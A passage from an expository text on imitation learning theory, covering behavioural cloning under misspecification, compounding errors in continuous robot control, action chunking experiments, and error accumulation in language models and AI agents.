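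A faster approach starts the learner's practice from states in the demonstrations, so it doesn't have to find them by trial and error. Under misspecification, some of this practice may be wasted. A humanoid might learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point but never be able to reach that point itself. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues add starting states from other data, such as imperfect robot demonstrations. They prove that this helps when the added states cover the states that the best policy in the learner's family would visit.

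### Three regimes

Spencer and colleagues sort imitation problems by whether the family contains the expert's policy and whether the expert visits every state that the copy will reach. To concentrate on misspecification, they assume unlimited data. The bounds use the error rate ε on the expert's visits and the recoverability constant u, the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert then takes over:

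| Regime | Family contains the expert | Expert covers the copy's states | Cloning loses at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | 0 |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes | the smaller of CuHε and H²ε |
| Hard | No | No | H²ε |

The constant C in the middle row limits the density ratio, which is the copy's share of visits to a state divided by the expert's share. For the log-loss copy of the pump operator, this ratio is about 0.37 when the pump is running and 6.7 when it is off.

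At any step, the copy's expected loss is at most u times its error rate in the states it reaches. It reaches each state at most C times as often as the expert does, so this error rate is at most Cε. Summing over H steps gives the bound CuHε. For a copy that always leaves the pump alone, C = 10, ε = 0.1 and u = 1, so the bound is 1 per step, compared with an actual long-run loss of 0.9.

A small change would move the pump into the hard regime. Suppose the pump freezes if it stays off for two steps in a row, and only a heater can thaw it. The expert always restarts the pump at once, so no recording shows a frozen pump or the heater in use. The density ratio for "frozen" is therefore infinite. Here, Spencer and colleagues argue, the learner has to query the expert to avoid the H²ε bound in general.

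### Reweighting the demonstrations

In the Goldilocks regime, the demonstrations already contain the expert's answers in all the relevant states, but in the wrong proportions. Spencer and colleagues' ALICE (short for Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts) corrects the proportions with a simulator:

1. The current copy runs in the simulator, which shows how often it visits each state.
2. The learner estimates the density ratio for each recorded state.
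3. It multiplies the loss on each recorded action by this ratio and fits a new policy.
4. It repeats these steps, combining the losses from all rounds.

For the pump, the first round weights the "off" visits by 6.7 and the "running" visits by 0.37. The weighted data are two-thirds "off", so the new p is 1/3. Further rounds settle at p ≈ 0.48. Asking the expert gives the same result but requires new questions.

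The loss is guaranteed to be at most uH(ε + γ), where γ is the error in the estimated ratios. This bound removes the factor C, but ε now means the error on the reweighted data. In the pump example, that error is 50%, whereas 10% is possible on the expert's visits. The loss can therefore still be large even though it grows only linearly with the horizon. Estimated ratios can be unreliable, so in practice Spencer and colleagues often raise them to a power between 0 and 1 to make the weights more equal.

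Another version of ALICE compares the states that follow the copy's actions with the states the expert visited. It doesn't need a bounded density ratio, but the learner must be able to return to the expert's distribution of states in one step. If recovery takes k steps, the loss can again be of order H²ε, whereas an interactive expert can keep it to order kHε.

### Benchmarks in the easy regime

Spencer and colleagues wanted to test these ideas on standard control tasks, but found that ordinary cloning already did nearly as well as the expert on most of them. These are some of their results with 25 demonstrations, averaged over seven runs:

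| Task | Expert's reward | Clone's reward |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 |
| Hopper | 3,554 | 3,258 |
| Walker2d | 5,496 | 5,349 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,487 | 4,605 |
| Ant | 4,186 | 3,353 |

The largest shortfall was on Ant, where the rewards also varied widely. The experts were policies trained by reinforcement learning, and the clones were neural networks large enough to represent them well. Spencer and colleagues report that, with stronger optimization and different networks, cloning also gave reasonable results on tasks where earlier papers had found it weak.

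These results explain why cloning can do well on benchmarks and badly on real robots, but they do not test ALICE, because cloning left almost no room for improvement. Spencer and colleagues only speculate that the Goldilocks regime is common in practice. They call for benchmarks in which the learner's policy family differs from the expert's but the demonstrations still cover the necessary states.

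### Representing values instead of actions

*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* later created such a mismatch by shrinking the learner. The expert networks had two layers of 64 units, and the learners had between 2 and 64 units per layer. Each learner had either ten demonstrations (cloning) or ten rounds of questions to the expert (DAgger). In four control tasks, both methods did well with 64 units per layer but got worse as the networks shrank, so questioning the expert wasn't enough to make up for a small network.

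The paper's own method, OVI, did better at every size. It uses the expert's value function, which gives the expected reward from taking an action and then following the expert. This function can be much simpler than the policy. Suppose that in each of 1,000 states, two of the ten actions are equally good and the rest are bad. An expert that picks one of the good actions in each state could have any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ policies, but all of them have the same value function. A learner judged only on reward doesn't need to reproduce the expert's choices between equally good actions.

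OVI works through the steps of the episode in order. At each step it asks the expert for actions in states that the copy reaches, then finds the candidate value function that scores the expert's actions furthest above the copy's. It then makes the copy more likely to choose actions with high scores under this function and repeats the comparison. The number of questions it needs depends on the number of candidate value functions, not the number of possible policies. However, the bound grows with the fifth power of the horizon, and the experiments used a simplified version with one policy for all steps.

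Demonstrations alone can't provide this advantage in general. The paper constructs two-step problems with only two candidate value functions, one of which is correct. Even in these problems, any method without interaction needs a number of demonstrations proportional to the number of states.

### What sharing can gain

The pump's shared row did harm because the expert acts differently in the two states. If the expert acted the same way in both, sharing a row would pool their data. Sharing can also fill gaps in the demonstrations.

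Suppose an expert switches the heating on below a certain temperature. The thermometer has 3,000 equally likely readings, and the demonstrations contain 50 independent ones. A lookup table has no data for about 98% of future readings. If the learner is restricted to single-threshold rules, the demonstrations leave the action undetermined only for readings between the highest one at which the expert heated and the lowest one at which it didn't. This gap contains about 4% of readings on average, and a learner that puts its threshold in the middle of it errs on about 1% of all readings.

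Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, in *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning* (2021), proved a general version of this. Their expert gives each action a score, which is a weighted sum of d known features, and takes the action with the highest score. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the imitation gap from N demonstrations is at most of order

- dH²/N if the expert's weights may differ at each step
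- dH/N if the weights are the same at every step.

These bounds replace the number of states S in the tabular rates with d, so they hold even when there are infinitely many states.

It is harder to identify the states where the learner's guesses are certain to be right. MIMIC-MD, which combines copying with matching, must identify them because it simulates the expert only in states where the expert's action is known. In a table, the uncertain share is the missing mass, which is at most of order S/N. For a linear expert with two actions and states spread evenly over a sphere, Rajaraman and colleagues proved that the uncertain share is of order d^(3/2)/N, up to logarithmic factors.

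These gains depend on choosing a family of policies that includes the expert's. If the expert used different thresholds by day and by night, the single-threshold learner would make mistakes that more data could not correct.

### Error that grows with the length of the episode

The pump copy went wrong because its actions changed which states it visited. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example showing that a shared parameter can also make errors grow without any such change.

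An expert writes a 0 or a 1 at each of H steps. In most episodes it chooses each digit by tossing a fair coin. In one episode out of H, the expert writes only 1s, and the learner can recognize these episodes from the start. The learner's policy has one adjustable number, θ, between 0 and 1. It writes a 1 with probability σ(θ) in the rare episodes and σ(θ/√H) in the common ones, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

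With H = 100 and θ = 0, the copy always tosses a fair coin, which is exactly right in 99% of episodes. With θ = 1, it writes a 1 with probability 0.73 in the rare episodes and 0.525 in the common ones. Raising θ from 0 to 1 reduces the log loss of a rare episode by 38, or 0.38 on average over all episodes. It increases the log loss of a common episode by about 0.12, so cloning yields θ = 1. The rare episodes have this much influence because the log loss sums 100 penalties in each.

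The squared Hellinger distance between trajectory distributions can't exceed 2, so it limits the influence of rare episodes. By this measure, cloning chooses the wrong θ:

| Steps (H) | Distance with θ = 0 | Distance with θ = 1, cloning's choice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.081 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.063 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.062 | 309 |

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) had already shown that, even with unlimited data, the squared Hellinger distance of cloning's policy from the expert's can be about H times that of the best policy in the family. The ratio has no upper limit if some policies in the family give probability zero to actions that the expert takes. Foster and colleagues' guarantees, in which the horizon had no such effect, assumed that the family contained the expert's policy.

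The demonstrations contain enough information to avoid this growth. Rohatgi and colleagues use the ρ-estimator, a statistical technique that compares candidate policies in pairs by the probability each assigns to the recorded trajectories. It limits the influence of any one trajectory and chooses the candidate that does best in its least favourable comparison. The chosen policy's distance from the expert is at most a constant times that of the closest candidate, plus a sampling error. But the search is impractical for large families of policies.

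Changes to the log loss that take less computation can make it more reliable but can't remove the factor H. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that this limit applies to any method that fits one step at a time, even with exact knowledge of the expert's policy, and to some interactive methods. But in their construction, the best policy's distance from the expert is 2⁻ᴴ. For 100 steps, that is about 10⁻³⁰, so even an error 100 times as large would be negligible. The theorem rules out a better general guarantee for these methods, but it doesn't show that they must do badly in practice.

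Rohatgi and colleagues also studied how much computation a better guarantee requires. They used policies whose action probabilities depend on a weighted sum of d known features, with the same weights at every step. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can keep the factor constant, or even make it grow more slowly than every fixed power of H and d. Jiang and colleagues found a more exact answer for two actions and bounded weights:

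| Method | Distance compared with the best policy's, up to constants and logarithms | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Modified log loss | H | Efficient |
| ρ-estimator applied to blocks of K steps | H/K | Grows rapidly with K |
| Jiang and colleagues' method | The smaller of √H and d | Efficient |
| Full ρ-estimator | Constant | Impractical |

Their method gives less weight to unusual trajectories that would otherwise pull the fit away from the typical ones. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can improve on √H for every number of features, unless all problems in NP have efficient randomized solutions, which most computer scientists doubt. This limit applies to methods that return a policy from the family or a random mixture of such policies, so efficient methods that return other kinds of policy might do better.

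Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026) argue in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* that the factor H comes from the choice of distance. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average amount by which the copy's log loss on a whole trajectory exceeds the expert's. Cloning minimizes this directly. For bounded log losses, they prove that cloning comes within a constant factor of the best policy in the family, however long the episode. The horizon appears only in the sampling error, which is of order H/N for a fixed family and shrinks with more data.

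Both results are correct, but they rank the policies differently. In the coin example with 100 steps, the KL divergence is 0.69 for θ = 0 and 0.44 for θ = 1, so cloning's choice, θ = 1, is better by that measure. In imitation, though, reward usually matters more. If the total reward lies between 0 and 1, the copy with θ = 0 loses at most 0.01 on average, because it is wrong only in the rare episodes. The copy with θ = 1 can lose about 0.2, for example if the reward depends on whether an episode contains more than 51 1s.

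## Continuous actions in robot control

Every table so far has had a finite list of actions. A steering angle or a robot joint's target position can take any value in a range, so exact values almost never repeat and counting no longer works.

A learner can still estimate the action from nearby examples. Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, and the expert's action is an unknown function of it with a slope of at most 1. With 100 random examples, the nearest one is about 0.005 away on average, so copying its action gives an average error of at most about 0.005. More examples shrink this error but don't remove it. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that for functions of this kind, n examples allow an error of order 1/n, while the expected share of actions that are not exactly right stays at 100%. (Two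 examples would be enough if the learner knew that the function was a straight line.)

With continuous actions, the share of exact matches is not a useful measure, because it is zero whether the copy's action is off by a millimetre or a metre. The error rate ε is then 1, and the H²ε bound is no smaller than the total reward. Foster and colleagues' guarantee for deterministic experts fails too, because it depends on the probability that the copy and the expert ever choose different actions. Continuous control needs a measure of the distance between the two actions, but a small distance guarantees much less than a small ε does.

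### How a small error grows

Suppose action a moves an object from position x to 1.5x + a. The expert wants to keep the object at zero and chooses a = −1.5x, which returns it there in one step. Every demonstration starts at zero and stays there, so the recordings contain only one state and one action, both zero, and don't show how the expert would respond to a deviation.

Two copies can make the same error of 0.001 at zero and then behave very differently:

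| Position after | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy that always outputs 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.11 | 6.6 | 22,115 |
| Copy that outputs −1.5x + 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

More recordings from zero would not help the learner choose between them, and greater accuracy at zero would not help much. If the first copy's error were a thousand times smaller, it would reach 6.6 only 17 steps later.

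### Stable systems can fail too

This example is unstable, since any deviation grows unless somebody corrects it. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that errors can also grow exponentially in systems that correct themselves. Their stability condition compares two runs with different starting positions and different actions. After t steps, the distance between the runs must be at most

C · ρᵗ · (distance at the start) + Σ C · ρ^(t−k) · (difference between the actions at step k)

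where ρ is less than 1, so the effect of any push fades exponentially. The condition holds both when the system runs by itself and when the expert controls it. The expert is also deterministic, and the expert's policy and the system are both smooth, meaning that their slopes and curvatures are limited.

The result applies to learners that return what Simchowitz and colleagues call simple policies. Such a policy has no memory, its average action varies smoothly with the state, and any random noise in its actions has the same distribution in every state. In their problems, a learner can reach a small error on the states the expert visits, but for every simple policy there are some problems where its loss is at least of order 1.05ᴴ times that error, up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. 1.05ᴴ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

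The core of the proof is a pair of systems that produce identical demonstrations. With one choice of the proof's constants, the position has two coordinates, x and y, and changes as follows when nobody acts:

- System 1: next x = 1.5x + 0.75y, next y = −0.75x
- System 2: next x = −0.875x + 0.75y, next y = 0

Both systems return to zero by themselves. In System 1, a positive x makes y negative, which pulls x back. The demonstrations start with x = 0, and in both systems the expert keeps it there by adding −0.75y to x, which cancels the influence of y. Near zero, a smooth copy that reproduces this must add roughly −0.75y + kx, where the recordings don't determine k. The copy therefore also cancels the influence that corrects x in System 1. The next x is (1.5 + k)x in System 1 and (k − 0.875)x in System 2. Deviations shrink in System 1 only if k is between −2.5 and −0.5, and in System 2 only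 if k is between −0.125 and 1.875. For any k, deviations grow by at least 19% per step in one of the systems.

Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would not copy the expert. The first small deviation in x comes from a separate region where the expert's rule is too complicated to learn exactly from a finite sample.

The limit applies to every method that learns from recordings alone and returns a simple policy, even if the method knows the cost function. The limit depends on the learner not knowing how the system moves, because a learner that knew this could consider only policies that keep the system stable. The result is worse if the system is unstable without the expert. The loss can then grow like 2ᴴ for any policy, including one with memory, provided the state has enough dimensions.

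### Changes to the policy or the data

In one dimension, more complex policies can escape the exponential growth. Suppose the multiplier in the first example is either 1.5 or −1.5, and the learner doesn't know which. A rule of the form a = kx makes deviations grow by a factor of at least 1.5 per step in one of the two cases. Simchowitz and colleagues describe several rules that avoid this:

- A policy with memory can watch where the object goes after one step, work out the multiplier and cancel the motion from then on.
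- A policy that depends on the time step can alternate between −1.5x and 1.5x. One of these cancels the motion, so the deviation at most triples before it disappears.
- A random policy can choose between the same two actions by coin toss. The deviation triples or vanishes at each step, and the chance that it survives t steps is 1/2ᵗ. If the loss per step can't exceed 1, a starting deviation of 0.001 gives an expected loss of at most about 0.011 at any step.
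- A policy that isn't smooth can switch between the two actions at certain distances from zero, which removes the deviation within three steps.

Better data can also help. A demonstration that started away from zero would show how the expert responds to a deviation. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that if the expert's states are spread out widely and smoothly enough, and the expert keeps the system stable, the loss of ordinary cloning with a smooth policy does not grow exponentially. The loss is then at most of order H times the policy's total error on the states the expert visits, plus a small term for the edges of the data.

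They also trained neural networks on their hard but stable system. During training, the ordinary clone's error on held-out demonstrations fell, but it deviated more from the expert in use. Over long runs, random actions did better than every learned policy because the system kept returning to zero. Diffusion Policy, a network that generates actions by gradually removing random noise, did better than ordinary cloning, and better still when it executed four or eight actions at a time.

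This system was built to be a worst case. In Foster and colleagues' walking experiment, which also used continuous actions, the clone's loss grew only in proportion to episode length.

### Sorting actions into bins

Many robot systems use quantization, which makes continuous actions discrete by dividing the range of each action into bins. The policy then learns a probability for each bin. According to *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, this restores the guarantees of the log loss, so the error from limited data again shrinks at the best possible rate.

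Dividing actions into bins only partly restores the tabular case, because the states, such as camera images, remain continuous and the learner still needs function approximation. The robot also executes one representative action for each bin, which introduces a rounding error that more demonstrations do not reduce. Narrower bins reduce this error but leave fewer examples in each bin. With six joints and ten bins per joint, there are already a million possible combinations.

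Rounding errors can compound like any others. Suppose the bins in the first example are 0.01 wide and zero lies on the edge between two of them, so the available actions closest to zero are 0.005 and −0.005. A copy that always outputs 0.005 drifts to about 33 after 20 steps, whereas one that rounds −1.5x to the nearest available action never moves more than 0.005 from zero.

The paper's guarantee therefore requires that the system be stable under the expert's control and that a small change in the state change the expert's bin probabilities only slightly. Under these conditions, the loss from rounding grows at most polynomially with the horizon. A deterministic expert breaks the second condition at the edge of a bin, where a tiny change in the state moves all the probability to the next bin. A relaxed version of this condition ignores action differences smaller than a chosen size.

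Some methods learn their representative actions from the demonstrations instead of using equal bins. Learned actions can have a small average rounding error on the expert's actions and still violate the smoothness condition, which can make the loss large. Equal bins are safer because they limit the rounding error for every action, including ones the expert never took. The paper also proposes a method that uses a model of the system and doesn't need the smoothness condition.

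### The controller between the copy and the motors

In many robot arms, the copy's output is a target position, which a controller turns into a turning force on each joint:

torque = K_p · (target − position) − K_d · velocity + gravity compensation

The gain K_p sets the stiffness, or how hard the joint pulls towards the target, and the gain K_d sets the damping. Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, studied how these gains affect a copy's errors. For a single joint with independent random errors of intensity σ², the long-run variance of the position error is σ²K_p/(2K_d), so it doubles when the stiffness doubles and halves when the damping doubles.

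Seo's upper limit on the probability that the copy strays too far from the expert's path depends on the controller's amplification multiplied by the copy's prediction error. If one controller setting has twice the prediction error of another but a quarter of the amplification, its limit is lower. This fits experiments by Bronars and colleagues, cited by Seo, in which soft, heavily damped arms succeeded more often even though the copies predicted the demonstrator's actions less accurately.

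The analysis assumes that the errors are independent from one step to the next. Softer gains can smooth out the jitter these errors cause, but they can't correct a constant error in the target, which makes the joint settle in the wrong position whatever the gains are.

### Why predicting several actions helps

Most recent robot policies predict a chunk of actions from one observation and execute several of them before the next observation. Two systems from 2023, ACT and Diffusion Policy, made this common. It is puzzling that this method works, since a robot that ignores new images should be slower to correct its errors. In August 2026, two groups offered different explanations.

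Lazzati and colleagues compared chunks with delayed policies. A delayed policy chooses a new action at every step, but bases it on an image from several steps earlier. It therefore makes as many decisions as an ordinary policy and doesn't commit to a sequence of actions. The table gives success rates in percent on simulated tasks with human demonstrations:

| Tasks | Current image | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay at each step |
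|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On Libero, a fixed delay gave nearly all the benefit of action chunks, or even more, so neither making fewer decisions nor committing to a sequence of actions can be essential there. Lazzati and colleagues give two reasons why older images help, one of which is the demonstrators' memory. When people opened a drawer, they paused for several steps after reaching the handle, while the image hardly changed. A policy that sees only the current image learns to wait with some probability, as the clone of the two-loop expert did. An image from before the pause shows more clearly when to move.

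The other reason is that an older state has had less time to drift from the demonstrations. For smooth, deterministic systems, Lazzati and colleagues proved that errors over H steps can grow like 2ᴴ with an ordinary policy, but at most like (k + 1)^(H/k) with chunks of k actions or a delay of k steps. For 100 steps and k = 10, the factor falls from about 10³⁰ to 3 × 10¹⁰. When the actions are target positions that the robot reaches almost at once, the growth is only of order H² with an ordinary policy and H²/k with chunks or a delay.

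On Robomimic, a fixed delay gave only part of the benefit of chunks. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest to "implicit ensembling", in which a network that predicts chunks learns to predict the same action from the current image and from earlier ones, and combines these predictions over an episode. The random-delay column reports a test of this idea that uses the same network but chooses one of its delays at random at each step. Random delays came close to chunks on Tool Hang and matched or exceeded them on three tasks with a real arm, with 50 demonstrations per task and 50 trials per method. Explicit ensembles of separate networks did better still and raised success on the Transport task from 12.6% to 41.5%. But ensembles often improve predictions for other reasons, so the random-delay test is better evidence for how chunks work.

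These experiments used 15 to 20 actions per second. At 50 to 60 actions per second, delayed policies could not replace action chunks, although treating every five actions as one improved the delayed policies considerably.

In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) changed the demonstrator instead. Their networks took two images as input and always predicted 15 actions, but executed 1 to 15 of them before the next observation. With human demonstrations, performance on four simulated tasks was best when the networks executed an intermediate number of actions. With demonstrations from programs or trained policies that had no memory, executing one action at a time worked best. On a task that involves screwing a leg into a table, they then gave the program hidden plans, pauses of up to 16 steps and repeated attempts to align the leg, which made executing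 several actions at a time useful again.

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether compounding errors could explain the pattern. With only 100 demonstrations, executing four actions at a time was best even when the demonstrator had no memory. Between 200 and 1,000 demonstrations, adding data changed the best number of actions only slightly. Three DAgger-like rounds of 40 expert corrections each also made little difference. They conclude that chunks mainly make up for the policy's lack of memory, which is a form of misspecification.

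The two papers agree that human demonstrators' memory matters, but disagree about how much. Across the 90 Libero tasks, Lazzati and colleagues found little correlation between the benefit of chunks and their measure of the demonstrator's memory. Differences in the amount of data may explain part of the disagreement. Libero has 50 demonstrations per task, whereas Zeng and colleagues mostly used at least 200 and found that compounding errors mattered at 100.

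Thomas Zhang and colleagues (2025) had earlier found that chunks helped on Tool Hang even with a deterministic, memoryless expert and a fully observed state, which is harder to reconcile with the memory explanation. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the cause was either too little data or the removal of failed demonstrations, which could have made the expert look as if it had memory. The second suggestion is doubtful, because if the expert's action is a fixed function of the state, discarding failed episodes doesn't change the action recorded in any state.

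The explanations also lead to different advice. Lazzati and colleagues report that policies with a long history of images usually perform poorly, which they attribute to a need for more data. Zeng and colleagues found that, with enough data, a longer history made chunks unnecessary. They tested two real tasks, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding paper into a small bag. Policies that executed two actions at a time succeeded in 50% and 60% of trials with two images, and in 90% and 85% with eight images. With two images, policies did best when they executed eight actions at a time, succeeding in 75% and 80% of trials. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the results show fairly clearly that a longer history helps policies that execute two actions at a time, but not that it beats the best use of chunks. With 12 images, the best results fell back to 75%.

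### From 12 to 200 demonstrations on a low-cost arm

How many demonstrations does a real robot need? Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, measured this on an arm whose parts cost a few hundred dollars. The task was to put a green ball in a basket within 30 seconds while ignoring two red balls. One operator recorded the demonstrations, and Cowling trained four kinds of policy on nested sets of 12 to 200. Over 17 days, the arm made 1,340 scored attempts from fixed ball positions. The main results, as successes out of attempts, were:

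| Demonstrations | 12 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT, trained from scratch | 1/40 | 11/40 | 18/40 | 37/40 | 35/40 |
| π0.5, pretrained on other robots | 16/40 | 28/40 | 27/40 | 30/40 | 29/40 |
| SmolVLA, a smaller pretrained model | 2/40 | 4/40 | 21/40 | 14/40 | 15/40 |
| Diffusion Policy, idle start removed | 0/20 | 6/20 | 25/50 | 6/30 | 12/30 |

With 12 demonstrations, ACT usually closed its gripper in the wrong place. With 25 or 50, it usually reached the ball but often dropped it, and with 100 it rarely made either mistake. Doubling the demonstrations from 50 to 100 cut its failures from 22 to three, whereas the 1/N pattern of the tabular bounds would have halved them to 11.

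Pauses also caused failures here. In the recordings, the operator waited a median of 2.8 seconds before moving. Diffusion Policy trained on them never started moving in 106 of 110 attempts, but in only 15 of 150 after Cowling cut out the idle seconds. Chunk length may partly explain the failures. ACT predicts 3.3 seconds ahead, which usually includes the first movement, while Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA predict only about 1.6 seconds ahead. But π0.5 predicts no further ahead than SmolVLA, and it always started moving.

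How Cowling adapted π0.5 mattered more than the number of demonstrations. The results in the table come from retraining all of the weights in the part of the model that produces actions. Another method, which trained only 0.07% of the model's weights, succeeded in 4 of 110 attempts.

In the study, π0.5 had a clear advantage with 12 or 25 demonstrations, but this advantage was gone by 100. The study doesn't establish that ACT was better from then on. A difference of 37 to 30 successes could be chance, since two tests of the same trained policy from the same ten positions differed by two successes on average. The light was also dimmer for π0.5.

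The study also cannot show that π0.5 had reached its limit, because every policy of a given kind trained for the same number of steps. With 200 demonstrations, a policy therefore trained on each image about a seventeenth as often as with 12, which for π0.5 was only about twice.

ACT needed between 50 and 100 demonstrations to learn this task, with one kind of ball and test positions inside the area the demonstrations covered. The experiment cannot be used to predict the number needed for another task, or for objects and positions the demonstrations don't cover.

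## Language models as imitators of text

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Each token is an action chosen from a finite list, typically of about 50,000, whereas a robot arm's actions are continuous. The state is all the text so far, including any prompt from a user, and the environment only appends the chosen token to it. Training a model with the log loss to predict the next token of human text is therefore behavioural cloning, with the writers as the experts.

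Two of the conditions for an exact copy hold automatically. The environment works in the same way whoever is writing, and the state contains the whole history, so a writer whose next word depends on a much earlier one is still Markov. Every transition has probability 1, which leaves only the policy terms in the probability of a text with tokens t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on:

P(text) = π(t₁) · π(t₂ | t₁) · π(t₃ | t₁, t₂) · …

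By the chain rule of probability, a model with exactly the right next-token probabilities produces whole texts with exactly the right frequencies. Suppose a corpus consists of "it rained today" twice, "it snowed today" once and "she left early" once. A table of next-word probabilities fitted to this corpus gives "it" probability 3/4 as the first word, "rained" probability 2/3 after "it", and "today" probability 1 after "it rained". The product is 1/2, which is the share of "it rained today" in the corpus.

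### Why a table cannot write

Two different beginnings never lead to the same state, so this table can reproduce only the four recorded sentences. The row for a prompt that starts with "he" is empty.

With realistic texts, almost every row of the table is empty. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000²⁰ (about 10⁹⁴) texts of 20 tokens, and a corpus of ten trillion tokens contains at most 10¹³ of them. Most of the 10⁹⁴ are gibberish, but even if writers had only ten sensible choices at each token, there would be 10²⁰ texts, ten million times as many as the corpus could hold. A language model therefore has to generalise to respond to a new prompt.

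Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, doubts that this generalisation goes far. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, he argues that developers can train a model on perhaps 80% of what people ask, but that the remaining questions are too varied to cover, so the system ends up as "a giant lookup table essentially". The count above can't settle this, because it rules out only a literal table. Tests on new problems are more informative, and some models do well on them, as the running-sum experiment below shows.

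Hidden context is a separate difficulty. A doctor who writes "the scan shows a fracture" has seen the scan. A perfect clone would mention fractures as often as doctors do, but without the scan it would often be wrong about the particular patient. After writing that sentence, it would continue as if a scan had shown a fracture, much as the slot-machine clone treated its own first pull as evidence.

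### The argument that errors must accumulate

LeCun's best-known objection concerns length. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, and the errors are independent and final, the chance of still being correct after n tokens is

(1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.001, this probability is 90% after 100 tokens, 37% after 1,000 and 0.005% after 10,000. The calculation is the same as the earlier one for a clone that cannot recover from its first mistake. LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption" in the same interview, but Brown University (2026), reporting on a talk he gave, wrote that he still regards language models as essentially a dead end.

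The same formula can also support optimism. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use it to calculate how many steps a model completes with probability s when each step succeeds with probability p. The answer is ln s / ln p. For a 50% chance of success, an accuracy of 99% per step gives about 69 steps, 99.9% gives 693 and 99.99% gives 6,931. Each improvement multiplies the length by about ten but raises accuracy on a test of single steps by less than one percentage point.

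Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and asks whether real systems meet its three assumptions: that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that nothing can repair them.

### Is the error rate constant?

Some tokens matter more than others. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) divides a text into k key tokens, which carry its overall logic, and n − k easy ones with a much lower error rate:

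P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

This helps only if the share of key tokens falls as texts get longer. With error rates of 1% for key tokens and 0.001% for the rest, a text of 1,000 tokens, 20 of them key, is correct with probability 81%. At 10,000 tokens, the probability is 61% if 40 tokens are key but 12% if 200 are. With 200, the share of key tokens is unchanged, so the decay is again exponential and a single average error rate predicts it just as well.

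Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that AI agents, which are models that carry out a task through a series of actions, fail at a constant rate over the course of a task. Ord measured a task's length by the time a human needs for it. If the chance of failure per minute is constant, each agent has a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long. Ord has since concluded that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on.

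Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that data on success by task length can't establish that an agent's failure rate falls during a task. Suppose an agent fails at a rate of 10% per minute on half of all tasks and 1% per minute on the other half. The combined failure rate is 5.5% in the first minute but only 2.2% after 20 minutes, because by then the agent has failed most of the hard tasks. The agent appears to become more reliable, although its failure rate on each task is constant.

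Zhao also tested directly whether the error rate per step stays constant, using a task where every step can be checked. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, which both versions shared. The longer task also gave the models longer lists to read, which seemed to explain the largest part of the drop in accuracy. A step's difficulty thus depends on the task around it, and error rates measured on short tasks can underestimate error rates on long ones.

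### Are errors independent?

Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that mapped common words to numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns when it answered without first writing out its reasoning.

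The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the task went on, even though the scoring did not penalise a model again for an earlier wrong total. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' previous answers with a chosen mixture of right and wrong ones. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when all the previous answers were correct, so length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong answers, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they too got worse when it contained errors.

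A language model trained to imitate human text might be expected to continue errors that are already on the page. In human text, a wrong sum is more likely to follow a page of wrong sums than a page of correct ones, so continuing the errors can be good prediction.

Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) later found the same dependence elsewhere. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, they tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on long answers whose items a program can check. When 15% of the items so far were wrong, only about half of the later ones were right. Hard problems could produce this pattern even if earlier errors did not cause later ones, so they also edited the models' answers on a task where the model replaces each letter of a DNA sequence with its complement and no item depends on another. Corrupting earlier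 letters made the next one more likely to be wrong, and correcting them made it less likely, though by a smaller amount. Answer length had a separate effect, nearly all of which appeared within the first 67 letters.

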